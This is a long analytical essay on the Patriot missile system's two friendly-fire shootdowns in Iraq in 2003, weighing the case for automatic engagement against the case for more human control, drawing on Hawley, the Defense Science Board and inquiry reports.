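# Missile defence and friendly-fire risk in the use of Patriot in Iraq, 2003

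## Patriot's task and engagement modes in 2003

Patriot is a mobile surface-to-air missile system that the US Army has used since the mid-1980s. The Army bought it to shoot down aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 onward added a limited ability to hit tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles that fly under power briefly after launch and then follow an unpowered arc to their target. Crews first used that ability in combat against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. By March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, Patriot's main task had become defence against ballistic missiles.

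Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted eleven engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and apparently all succeeded. The other two were against coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three aircrew. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who operate it. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. After the war, a general asked the laboratory to explain how Patriot crews had killed their own side, which the military calls fratricide.

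### The battery and the people in it

The smallest Patriot unit that can fight alone is the battery, or fire unit. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a pre-war Army field manual, a battery has one radar, one control station, eight launchers, a truck-mounted power plant and a set of antenna masts for communications. The radar searches the sky, tracks what it finds, helps distinguish friend from enemy, and guides the battery's missiles to the target. The launchers have no crew aboard during a fight and receive commands from the control station by fibre-optic cable or radio.

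The control station is a truck-mounted shelter containing the weapons control computer, the radios and the operators' consoles. Two people run the engagement, the tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant (course slides, MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004). In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Tim Carey, who ran the Patriot line at the manufacturer, Raytheon, said that in heavy fighting both soldiers view the same display and confirm targets together. The display resembles an air traffic controller's screen, with icons for friend, foe and unknown moving across a map.

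The battalion, the level above the batteries, has its own control station. A tactical director there directs the engagements of several batteries, with the help of an assistant. A panel between their consoles shows the status of every battery in the battalion. According to the manual, the tactical director uses one voice circuit to brigade headquarters for identification, and the assistant uses another for engagements.

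A Patriot battery can exchange data only in Patriot's internal format, while the battalion station can also use the formats of brigade headquarters, the Air Force and ships. The battery therefore gets its data on the wider air picture through its battalion, and if that link is poor, it has little information beyond what its own radar provides.

### From detection to intercept

An engagement starts when the radar detects an object and the system opens a track, a running record of where the object is and how it moves. The system then classifies the track largely by how the object flies, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes on a radar's emissions).

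Identification is the separate task of determining which side an object belongs to. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query to which a friendly aircraft's equipment should send back the correct reply. The manual lists three possible results: friendly, hostile and unknown. A correct reply marks an aircraft as friendly, but the lack of a reply may mean that it is an enemy or a friend with broken equipment.

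In Patriot, classification and identification were not independent, although classification nominally came first. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of the Tornado inquiry, explains that the system recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. An aircraft that failed to reply was therefore slightly more likely to be classified as a missile.

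Operators can add information the radar can't supply by querying the aircraft again, checking the track's flight history, or asking other sources, if available, such as AWACS, the Air Force's airborne radar planes. They also apply the rules of engagement, which set out what a battery may shoot at and on whose authority.

After the decision to fire, the computer selects a launcher, loads the target data into a missile and sends the launch command. The radar picks up the outgoing missile and opens a two-way data link to it, and the computer steers it towards the target until the missile's own seeker can take over. An operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Hawley's later and more personal account of his years with the system.

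### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at a qualifying target unless an operator stops it. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides call these management by consent and management by exception, respectively. Management by exception is faster because operators process less of the information.

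In semi-automatic mode, the radar still finds the target, the computer still classifies it, and the system carries out the shot once the operator approves it. The operator can refuse approval, delay it while checking the track, or approve the shot and then abort the missile.

In automatic mode the operator can check a track, halt the engagement before launch and abort the missile afterwards, but must act in time. Hawley considered this control limited and described the mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a person could influence an engagement under way.

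Launcher status is controlled separately from the two modes. A launcher can fire at ready but not on standby, so a battery in automatic mode cannot fire if all its launchers are on standby. If the system is in automatic mode and already holds a qualifying track, bringing a launcher to ready causes it to fire, regardless of what the person who gave the order intended.

The automatic mode was older than Patriot's missile-defence role. A systems engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. When Patriot entered service, the Army's guidance was not to use the mode at all. The 1991 war against the Scuds changed that. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described the 2003 operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic"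 and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

That phrase doesn't mean that a computer alone released every shot. Hawley describes the batteries in the F/A-18 case as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a unit could apply the automatic setting specifically to ballistic missiles. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado.

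### The mission and the force

The Army manual gave Patriot the broad task of protecting troops and important sites against airborne threats at any height. The orders for Iraq were much narrower. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot was there to defend against tactical ballistic missiles. It also had a self-defence role against anti-radiation missiles, which makes sense because a single hit on a battery's only radar would blind the whole battery. It had no assigned role against aircraft.

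Under its 2003 orders, a battery was therefore not supposed to engage anything it recognised as an aircraft. For Patriot to shoot down a friendly jet, the screen had to show a missile where there was none. The crews were watching for missiles, not trying to tell enemy planes from friendly ones, in airspace where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign.

According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the coalition's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defence. As an exception, the rules of engagement let a battery fire on its own in self-defence, which mattered on the night the Tornado was shot down.

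Official counts of the force differ. The Defense Science Board lists up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four coalition nations, a total of 62, though it also uses a round figure of 60. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a press statement of December 2004, lists 41 active-duty Army batteries and 13 coalition ones, a total of 54, in eight countries. The American figures are close enough that the date of the count could explain the difference. The coalition figures differ by nine, and neither document breaks them down by nation. Any rate of accidents per battery therefore relies on an uncertain number of batteries.

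The interceptors came in two families, with the first in several versions:

- PAC-2, the older type, explodes close to its target and drives heavy fragments into it; a launcher carries four.
- GEM, the Guidance Enhancement Missile, is a PAC-2 with a quieter receiver and a better fuze, which let it engage ballistic missiles over a larger volume of sky.
- GEM+ is a further upgrade in the same line.
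- PAC-3 is a newer missile that destroys its target by hitting it directly; a launcher carries sixteen.

PAC-3 missiles were scarce. Boese reported in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that the Army had received just over 50 of them by the end of 2002, and that upgraded PAC-2s made most of the intercepts. "PAC-3" is also the name of the latest version of the whole Patriot system. Early military press releases used it in that sense and left the impression that only the new missile was in action.

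### The two shootdowns

The Tornado, a Royal Air Force GR4A with serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile struck it at 17,938 feet, just after it began its descent towards Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence puts the time at 2348 on 22 March 2003, which was 0248 on the 23rd in Kuwait, so sources give both dates. Both men aboard died instantly. The Ministry's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. The Patriot system had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the Patriot crew had fired within its rules and without negligence.

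The F/A-18C went down on 2 April. CBS News's *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* places it on a bombing run near Karbala, 50 miles south of Baghdad. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was alone in the aircraft and was killed. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its findings. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports the conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The system had classified a track as a tactical ballistic missile, and the shot followed an order to bring launchers to ready. It is less clear whether that track was the Hornet. Hawley's 2007 report says the aircraft itself was misclassified, but his *Patriot Wars* says the ballistic missile was a false track, with no real object behind it, and that the interceptor found the jet by bad luck.

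In a third friendly-fire incident, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt.

In both shootdowns, the display showed a missile that wasn't there, and people responsible for stopping missiles at short notice acted on it. This raises the question of whether the coalition was right to run Patriot so automatically to stop Iraq's missiles, or whether people could have kept more control over the decision to fire without letting missiles through. The engagement mode may have mattered less than the failures of identification and communication that put false missiles on the screen and left the crews with little to check them against.

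## The case for automatic engagement

The officers who ran Patriot in 2003 had planned for a far larger missile attack than the one Iraq made. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which protected US ground forces from air and missile attack, gave the pre-war estimate of the Iraqi force in a briefing: 40 Al Hussein, 200 Al Samoud and 200 Ababil-100 missiles, and 600 FROG-7 rockets. The Al Hussein was Iraq's long-range version of the Soviet Scud. The Al Samoud and Ababil-100 were newer Iraqi ballistic missiles with a much shorter range, and the FROG-7 was an old, unguided Soviet rocket. The estimate totalled 1,040 weapons, of which Patriot engaged nine.

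Missiles overwhelm a battery when too many arrive together, and the number Iraq could fire at once depended more on its launchers than on its stockpile. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the 1991 war, puts Iraq's arsenal at the start of that crisis at 500 to 1,000 Al Hussein missiles but only about 68 launchers. Still, a commander who believed the 2003 estimate had good reason to prepare for large raids. Even the Defense Science Board, which wanted more operator control after the 2003 war, accepted that a largely automatic design "would be needed for heavy missile attacks".

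### Chemical warheads and high intercepts

Planners also feared that some of the missiles would carry chemical warheads. Saddam Hussein had threatened to fire chemical Scuds at Israel before the 1991 war. On the first alert of that war, the Patriot crew at Dhahran airport in Saudi Arabia got the signal to put on gas masks and protective suits. In 2003, according to the Defense Science Board, the same worry led the coalition to aim for high-altitude intercepts over large defended areas.

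Air defenders distinguish between a mission kill, in which the interceptor knocks the missile off course, and a warhead kill, which destroys what the missile carries. A mission kill may be enough against an explosive warhead aimed at an airfield, but a chemical warhead that lands two miles off target can still release its agent, possibly on a camp. The defence therefore has to destroy the chemical warhead, preferably high up, where the agent has room to disperse.

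A high intercept leaves less time to launch the interceptor, because it happens earlier in the missile's fall than a low one. A larger defended area can have the same effect, because the interceptor may have to fly further to reach its target. In 1991 each battery had defended an area about 6 to 12 miles across. The Board judged the Iraqi missiles of 2003 to be somewhat demanding targets, because of their short range and what the coalition wanted from the intercepts. It conceded that they could also be considered easy targets, since they were slow and didn't break up in flight as the Scuds had.

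Some of the time pressure on the crews therefore came from the coalition's own aims. Relaxing those aims would have increased the risk of gas over crowded camps in Kuwait, and commanders expected a defence that let no missile through. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides make a crude comparison in which failing to fire could lead to thousands of deaths, while a wrong shot could bring down a friendly aircraft and kill fewer than ten people. An officer who accepted those numbers would naturally prefer the mode that fires unless somebody stops it.

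### Dhahran

The Army had already seen how much harm a single missile could do if it got past the defences. On the night of 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a metal warehouse near Dhahran housing more than 100 soldiers in transit. It killed 28 Americans and wounded 97, the worst single loss of US personnel in the campaign. According to the Army history, the Al Hussein, Iraq's modified Scud, had a payload of just 350 pounds, which Iraq had reduced to gain range. Even without a chemical warhead, a similar strike in 2003 could have killed more people.

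Six Patriot batteries protected the airfields and seaports of Dhahran. None fired, as the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure of the battery guarding the air base to an arithmetic error. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains it as follows:

- Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and had to convert that count before it could predict where a missile would appear next.
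- Its registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost a tiny fraction of the time. The loss grew the longer the computer ran.
- The radar used the prediction to set a "range gate", the small region in which it looked for the missile again. An error in time moved the gate away from the missile.

After eight hours, the radar's range gate had shifted by 20 percent. After about 20 hours, it had shifted by 50 percent, and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours, so its clock was off by about a third of a second and its range gate by 687 metres.

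The Army had received Israeli data on the shift two weeks before the Scud strike, and it released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

Dhahran is good evidence of the harm a missile can do if it gets through, but it does little to support automatic firing. The battery had no usable track on the Scud, so it could not have engaged it in either mode. The machine had failed, and so had the people who assumed that crews would never run it for so long. An officer could reasonably have concluded that the Army should be more determined to stop every missile and should also trust Patriot's software less. The Army seems to have drawn only the first of these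 conclusions.

### What the Army believed about 1991

Dhahran was an exception in the Army's account of the war. The official history credits Patriot with reducing the Scud to "a minor operational irritant". Patriot also had political value. The United States rushed batteries to Israel to help persuade its government not to retaliate, since retaliation could have split the coalition against Iraq. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander, predicted that historians would single out Patriot as the key to the war.

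Hawley writes that Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds encouraged a culture within the force of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Users also continued to believe that Patriot would not mistake aircraft for ballistic or anti-radiation missiles, although operational tests had shown problems with how it classified tracks.

This confidence rested on weak data. The Army's project manager claimed success against 70 percent of the Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind the figure did not support it. Data were lacking partly because US commanders in 1991 chose not to attach portable data recorders, fearing that the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Army learned of the clock error from their recordings.

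It isn't even clear that 1991 was a success for automatic engagement. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, soldiers in Patriot units at first had no part in the decision to fire, and units later switched to a manual mode that gave them one. Many batteries switched around the time of the Scud raids on Riyadh of 21–22 January, less than a week into the war, according to the Army history.

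A famous early Patriot interception probably never happened. The Army history describes a battery at Dhahran firing two missiles in the first hours of the air campaign, in what "seemed" to be the first combat engagement of a ballistic missile. The Department of Defense dates the first missile attack on the area to several days later, the evening of 20 January, and lists the earlier Patriot firings as reactions to false targets. Automatic engagement had therefore led to firings at false targets in its first days of combat. An Army document written during the war recorded one of them as an intercepted Scud, and so as evidence that automatic engagement worked.

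### Too complex and too fast

The technical argument for automatic engagement doesn't depend on how many Scuds Patriot intercepted in 1991. A Scud came down at five or six times the speed of sound. Patriot's radar picked it up during its descent, and the computer predicted its path and fired two interceptors, less than two seconds apart, with less than a minute left before impact. The interceptor and the Scud approached each other at nearly ten times the speed of sound, and the fuze had to set off the warhead at almost exactly the right instant. The missiles Iraq fired in 2003 were slower, but they gave less warning because they flew shorter distances.

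Hawley, who had argued since 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, accepts this premise. In *Patriot Wars* he writes that such an engagement is "too complex and time-limited" for direct human participation and needs more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides. He also recognises that operators can trust the machine too little as well as too much. Those who distrust it may hold it back when it should be left to engage automatically, and a raid by many missiles at once could overwhelm them.

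After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thought getting authorisation was often impractical against ballistic missiles, given the time available, and said the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to have no more missiles to fire. His account strongly supports the case for the 2003 arrangements, because it shows that human control can disable the defence if it sits too far up the chain of command.

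No human can calculate an intercept or steer the interceptor, and nobody proposed that one should, but the premise doesn't show that a human can't approve or reject a launch. The batteries that switched to manual launch in 1991 kept the computer's help with everything else, and a crew member fired when the system prompted. They did this against Scuds, which broke up as they fell, so that five missiles could look like fifteen on the screen. Crews could evidently approve at least some shots at ballistic missiles when they had a Scud's flight time and a satellite warning. The case for the automatic mode in 2003 has to be that shorter flights or larger raids left no time for that approval, which the complexity of the calculation doesn't establish.

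### How commanders judged the result

Praise for Patriot began on the first day of the war, when Major Trey Cate, a spokesman for the 101st Airborne Division, said that it had foiled both of that day's real attacks (Matise, 2003, *Missile attacks on U.S. troops in Kuwait foiled*). The soldiers who fired the first shots were just as convinced. On 2 April, the day Patriot missiles brought down the F/A-18, the Los Angeles Times published *Patriot Crew Remains a Believer in System* (2003), an article based on interviews with Specialist Nicholas Bunch and First Lieutenant Marsha Hackett, whose crew claimed the first kill of the war.

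In the 32nd Command's history of the campaign, its chief of staff, Colonel Charles Anderson, wrote more bluntly that critics' concerns about Patriot's lethality "should be forever silenced", according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. His remark makes more sense given that Patriot's supporters had heard for a decade that the weapon had hardly hit anything in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003, Patriot engaged nine missiles, and none of them caused damage.

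The Army was somewhat more careful with the evidence this time. Lieutenant General Joseph Cosumano, who headed its Space and Missile Defense Command, announced in autumn 2003 that the data showed hits on all nine missiles. Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* reports that the Army withheld the data while Central Command investigated the friendly-fire cases. Some of the Patriot recorders had not been running, so the analysts also used other sources, including Navy ships' radars.

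In its December 2004 statement, the U.S. Army said that Patriot had "undoubtedly saved many lives" and had prevented serious damage to coalition property or neighbouring countries. It expressed regret for the three deaths. In a later unit history, the Army claimed that the 32nd Command saved thousands of coalition and civilian lives. That is hard to believe without assuming chemical warheads or extraordinary luck on Iraq's side. If all nine missiles had killed as many people as the Dhahran Scud, the total would have been about 250. The Army's earlier claim of "many lives" is reasonable, but the unit history contains no argument to support "thousands".

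Colonel Anderson was defending Patriot's lethality, its ability to destroy what it shot at. Nine successes under a largely automatic protocol are evidence that the protocol could do the job, but they can't show that one with more human approval would have failed. The 32nd Command itself seems to have thought that human judgement mattered in these engagements. In its history, the command noted that batteries had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7. It also recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of batteries to ensure good decisions, which suggests that those officers had real decisions to make.

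### Whether the argument covers anti-radiation missiles

Nearly all of the case for automatic engagement concerns ballistic missiles. The pre-war estimate listed only ballistic missiles and rockets, and the arguments about chemical warheads, high intercepts and the Dhahran disaster also concern ballistic missiles. But Patriot shot down the Tornado after it was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile.

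An anti-radiation missile threatens a radar and the people near it, not a city or a camp of thousands. The best argument for treating it as urgently as a ballistic missile is that a battery that has lost its radar can't stop the next ballistic missile. That argument is serious only if the enemy has anti-radiation missiles and the means to launch them. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, said that the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre was the HARM, an American weapon. The Register's *Patriot missile* prints his analysis alongside extracts from the British inquiry summary. The inquiry didn't go as far as Postol, but it found that Patriot's criteria for recognising these missiles reflected the many types available worldwide and should have been much tighter, "based on the known threat from Iraq".

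The argument from speed is also weaker for anti-radiation missiles than for ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile near the end of its fall moves in a way that no aircraft can copy for long. An anti-radiation missile flies under power or glides towards the radar, and an aircraft descending to land near a battery can look much like one. Each second of delay reduces the chance of intercepting a real ballistic missile, but in the Tornado's case the inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had held fire, because its flight path was about to change. How long they could safely have waited is disputed, with estimates ranging from under ten seconds to about a minute.

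A crew launched the missile at the Tornado, so the shot may not have been automatic in the strict sense. But the habit of firing early on the basis of the computer's classification carried over from ballistic missile defence. The Army had no combat record to justify that habit against anti-radiation missiles, because its experience in 1991 was with Scuds.

The deaths of the Tornado's crew came from extending trust in automatic engagement to a threat for which the Army had made no comparable case. The loss of the F/A-18 was different. If Hawley's later account is right, radar interference produced the false track, and the batteries were using the automatic mode exactly as its proponents recommend. Anyone who accepts the case for automatic engagement therefore has to count Lieutenant White's death among its consequences.

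## The case for more human control

During the 30 days of main fighting, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board judged the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software "a poor match" for those conditions. It listed this third among the shortfalls, after poor identification of friendly aircraft and weak links between air defence systems, and said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. For Patriot itself, it proposed more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

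The Board complained that the Army had used a protocol suited to heavy raids in a war with about one missile engagement every three days. The Board also expected future wars to be harder on crews, because Patriot might have to fight missiles and aircraft at once.

The Board's full report is classified, but Hawley reproduced two unclassified extracts. One called for "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy", meaning that operators would understand and control each engagement. The other called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A Raytheon spokesman, Guy Shields, told SpaceNews in 2005 that the Board had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed, which is consistent with the critics' objections to the design itself.

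### What the two ratios show

The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, though 41,000 flights divided by nine missiles is nearer 4,600. When real missiles are this rare, false alarms make up a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms. Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, an error rate of about 0.005 percent. But because only nine real missiles came, those two errors made up 18 percent of its engagements. A crew that saw a missile on its screen therefore had more reason to doubt it than the error rate per flight would suggest.

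The Army didn't know beforehand that Iraq would fire so little. If Iraq had fired all 1,040 weapons in the pre-war estimate, there would have been about 39 friendly flights for each one, and the two mistaken shots would have been among hundreds of justified ones. The 4,000-to-1 ratio is therefore a weak criticism of how the Army set Patriot up before the invasion, but a better one of how it ran Patriot once the war was under way and the big raids hadn't come.

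The ratio also doesn't measure how often Patriot had a chance to make a mistake. Many flights never came near a battery, and others passed several. The Board thought batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. Multiplying 41,000 sorties by the 60 fire units gives about 2.5 million, but that assumes every flight passed every battery once. The ratio doesn't show how closely an aircraft resembles a missile on radar either. If the two look nothing alike, crews can trust a missile symbol no matter how many aircraft are flying.

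Hawley put the share of Patriot's engagements that were mistaken at 18 percent and called that rate unacceptable. Mistaken shots were clearly a substantial part of what Patriot did in the war, but eleven engagements are too few to say much more. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The rate also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. Had Iraq fired 90 and Patriot made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2 percent, but the same three men would have died. A pilot's chance of being shot down by Patriot on any one sortie was more than 3,000 times lower than 18 percent.

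The figure also mixes two kinds of target. Patriot fired at ten tracks it had classified as ballistic missiles, and one of those engagements brought down a friendly aircraft. It fired at one track it had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which was also a friendly aircraft. One case can't establish a rate, but it doesn't support the view that crews should trust the system equally against both kinds of target.

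### Brittle logic

Hawley worked on Army studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service in 1984. At the time, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way of fighting. Hawley writes that the studies supported the opposite view, at least against ordinary aircraft, because Patriot's engagement logic was too "brittle". By this he means that it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, which a person would have to judge instead.

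The logic came from Safeguard, a system that would have fought at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war. It suited that role because Safeguard's owners would have tolerated almost any risk at that point. Patriot works much lower, where there is more clutter and more chance of confusing objects, and in wars where shooting down a friendly jet is a disaster. Hawley argues that the Army never fully grasped how much this difference mattered. Because Patriot's operating mode was nearly all-or-none, a crew that doubted the logic could do little about it.

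The crowding of radars in Iraq may be an example of what he had in mind. John Pike, who ran the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, said in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. Postol suggested in the same article that batteries had picked up one another's radar signals and produced false targets, which the system then matched with real aircraft nearby. Postol did not have the classified data, but his theory fits the later account of the F/A-18 case by Hawley, who had read the inquiry documents. If they are right, the computer gave a definite answer in a situation that nobody had prepared it for.

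The Army had warnings of such errors from anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft in 1991 and from pre-war tests that exposed misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, developers didn't fully fix the problem in their software upgrades, and the information didn't reach crew training or battle procedures. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

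If Hawley is right about the tests, Patriot's developers were already relying on human judgement to make the system safe, while the Army was training crews to trust it without question. This is probably the critics' most damaging point, because defenders of automatic engagement treat human judgement as an extra that takes time.

Much of this depends on Hawley's word, because the test reports are not public. He also has a stake in the story, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He says a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The published version, *The Human Side of Automation* by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), appeared after the war and discusses the shootdowns, so readers can't check how exact the original warning was. But the Defense Science Board, which had no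 such stake, also concluded that crews needed more control.

### How the Army trained its crews

The Army's board of inquiry was harsher about the crews' preparation than most outside critics were. Its reports are classified, but Hawley quotes from them. The board considered Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". It criticised training that emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", and it found a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" among Patriot's developers and users.

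Hawley and colleagues explain that an operator needs to know the facts and rules of air defence, decide what to do in a given situation, and carry out the decision at the console. Instructors taught the rules in the classroom and the buttons on the simulator, but spent little time on how to decide. The drills taught trainees a fixed response to each thing they might see. This is a sensible way to teach soldiers to set up a launcher, but it leaves them badly prepared for a track that only looks like a missile.

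The training also gave crews a false idea of their own ability. They were good at the routines their units judged them on, so they believed they were ready for combat. The British inquiry considered the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, though on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. These findings are consistent, because a crew can fully meet the Army's standard when that standard is too low.

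Hawley writes that after the 1991 war the Army reduced its crews' training and experience levels, and tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery and battalion control stations. The critics can therefore accept Central Command's finding, reported by the American Forces Press Service, that the crew that shot down the Tornado was not negligent. If the crew killed two allies while competently following the procedures, the procedures needed changing.

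### A ladder of control

"More human control" can mean several different arrangements. Listed from the least control to the most, they are:

1. **Veto by a trained operator.** The battery is in automatic mode, but the operator has the skill to recognise a doubtful track and the habit of checking.
2. **Launchers on standby.** The battery remains in automatic mode, but nothing can fire until somebody orders a launcher to ready.
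3. **Automatic fire for ballistic missiles only.** The system may fire by itself at a ballistic missile. Against anything else, including an anti-radiation missile, it waits for the operator.
4. **Operator approval of every shot.** The battery is in semi-automatic mode for all targets.
5. **Approval by higher command.** The battery needs permission from outside before it fires.

Ordering launchers to standby is a crude form of control. A launcher on standby cannot fire at anything, even a ballistic missile, and once it is switched to ready, the crew has no more control over a particular target than it had before the order.

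Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator entirely. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits level five, and its automatic mode fits level six. Although these levels are adjacent, if the operator does nothing because he is unsure, distracted or out of time, Patriot fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

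A rule that an operator must approve every shot might not have saved the Tornado, because a crew launched the missile at it. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley believes that the tactical director who ordered the launchers from standby to ready only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that one of them would fire. If operator approval had been required, making the launchers ready would not have fired a missile.

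The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like standby, it prevents automatic engagements, but it requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley considered standby a poor solution and Weapon Safe a step back from full automation. The Army evidently thought that a modern Patriot battery could work with operator approval, at least in some conditions.

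Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say in the decision to fire without adding much time. This was his opinion, and he gave no figures to support it. The case for operator approval depends on this claim, because a pause of a few seconds matters only if the crew can't spare the time.

Approval by higher command takes longer, and the usual rule requiring it exempts self-defence. UPI (2003) described three standing conditions for firing at aircraft. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it hasn't positively identified as friendly, and under "weapons tight", only at what it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", the strictest, it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was acting in self-defence, so even weapons hold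 would have permitted the shot. The Air Force's rule after the loss of the F/A-18 removed the self-defence exception.

### Whether people can supervise the machine

The most awkward objection to the critics comes from Hawley himself, who has concluded that people are very poor at supervising automated systems and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Research cited by Hawley and colleagues suggests that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it.

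Besides getting bored, people who work with a reliable machine stop looking for evidence that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. They are slower to notice when something unusual happens and need time to understand it. Better software can make this worse, because operators who have rarely seen the system fail are less prepared when it does. The Pentagon has long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but in Hawley's experience that could mean little more than having someone sit at the console. He says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

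The objection is strongest against the veto, because bored or trusting operators fail to act. If the system needs an operator's approval to fire, inattention doesn't endanger friendly aircraft, though it does endanger the people under a real missile. But an operator can also approve whatever the computer recommends, and the Tornado case suggests that this happens. Hawley doesn't count such approval as effective control, which he says requires enough information to judge the engagement and enough expertise to understand that information.

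Putting people in charge does not guarantee good decisions either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, its shipboard air defence system, and concludes that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways. That helps the critics, because it suggests that the Army's habit of trusting the system was a choice. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner on the order of the ship's captain. Hawley lists that disaster among the warnings that Patriot's developers failed to heed.

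The investigators disagreed about how much a better operator could have done in the F/A-18 case. The Army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the missile was in the air. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. If the board was right, a trained operator with a veto could have saved Lieutenant White, but Hawley's view implies that operators had a veto only formally, since the Army had spent years teaching them not to use it.

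He answers his own objection by appealing to expertise. Research on skilled performance in similar jobs suggests that experts can keep track of a situation with less effort than novices and recover their grasp of it faster after an interruption. They become experts through years of practice on hard cases with a coach to correct them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from outside Patriot. The Army would also have had to keep soldiers in their jobs longer as well as change its courses, because it moved them too quickly for crews to reach that level.

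An Army test in 2006 shows how hard this was in practice. By then, engineers had rewritten Patriot's software to correct the faults found in Iraq, and the Army was trying out a larger battalion command post to give crews a better picture of the battle. According to Hawley, simulated fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". He blamed poor preparation of the test crews, so the result doesn't show that human control fails, but it gives little support to the idea that a new switch or rule would be enough. Even at the end of the decade, the Pentagon's testing director reported that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

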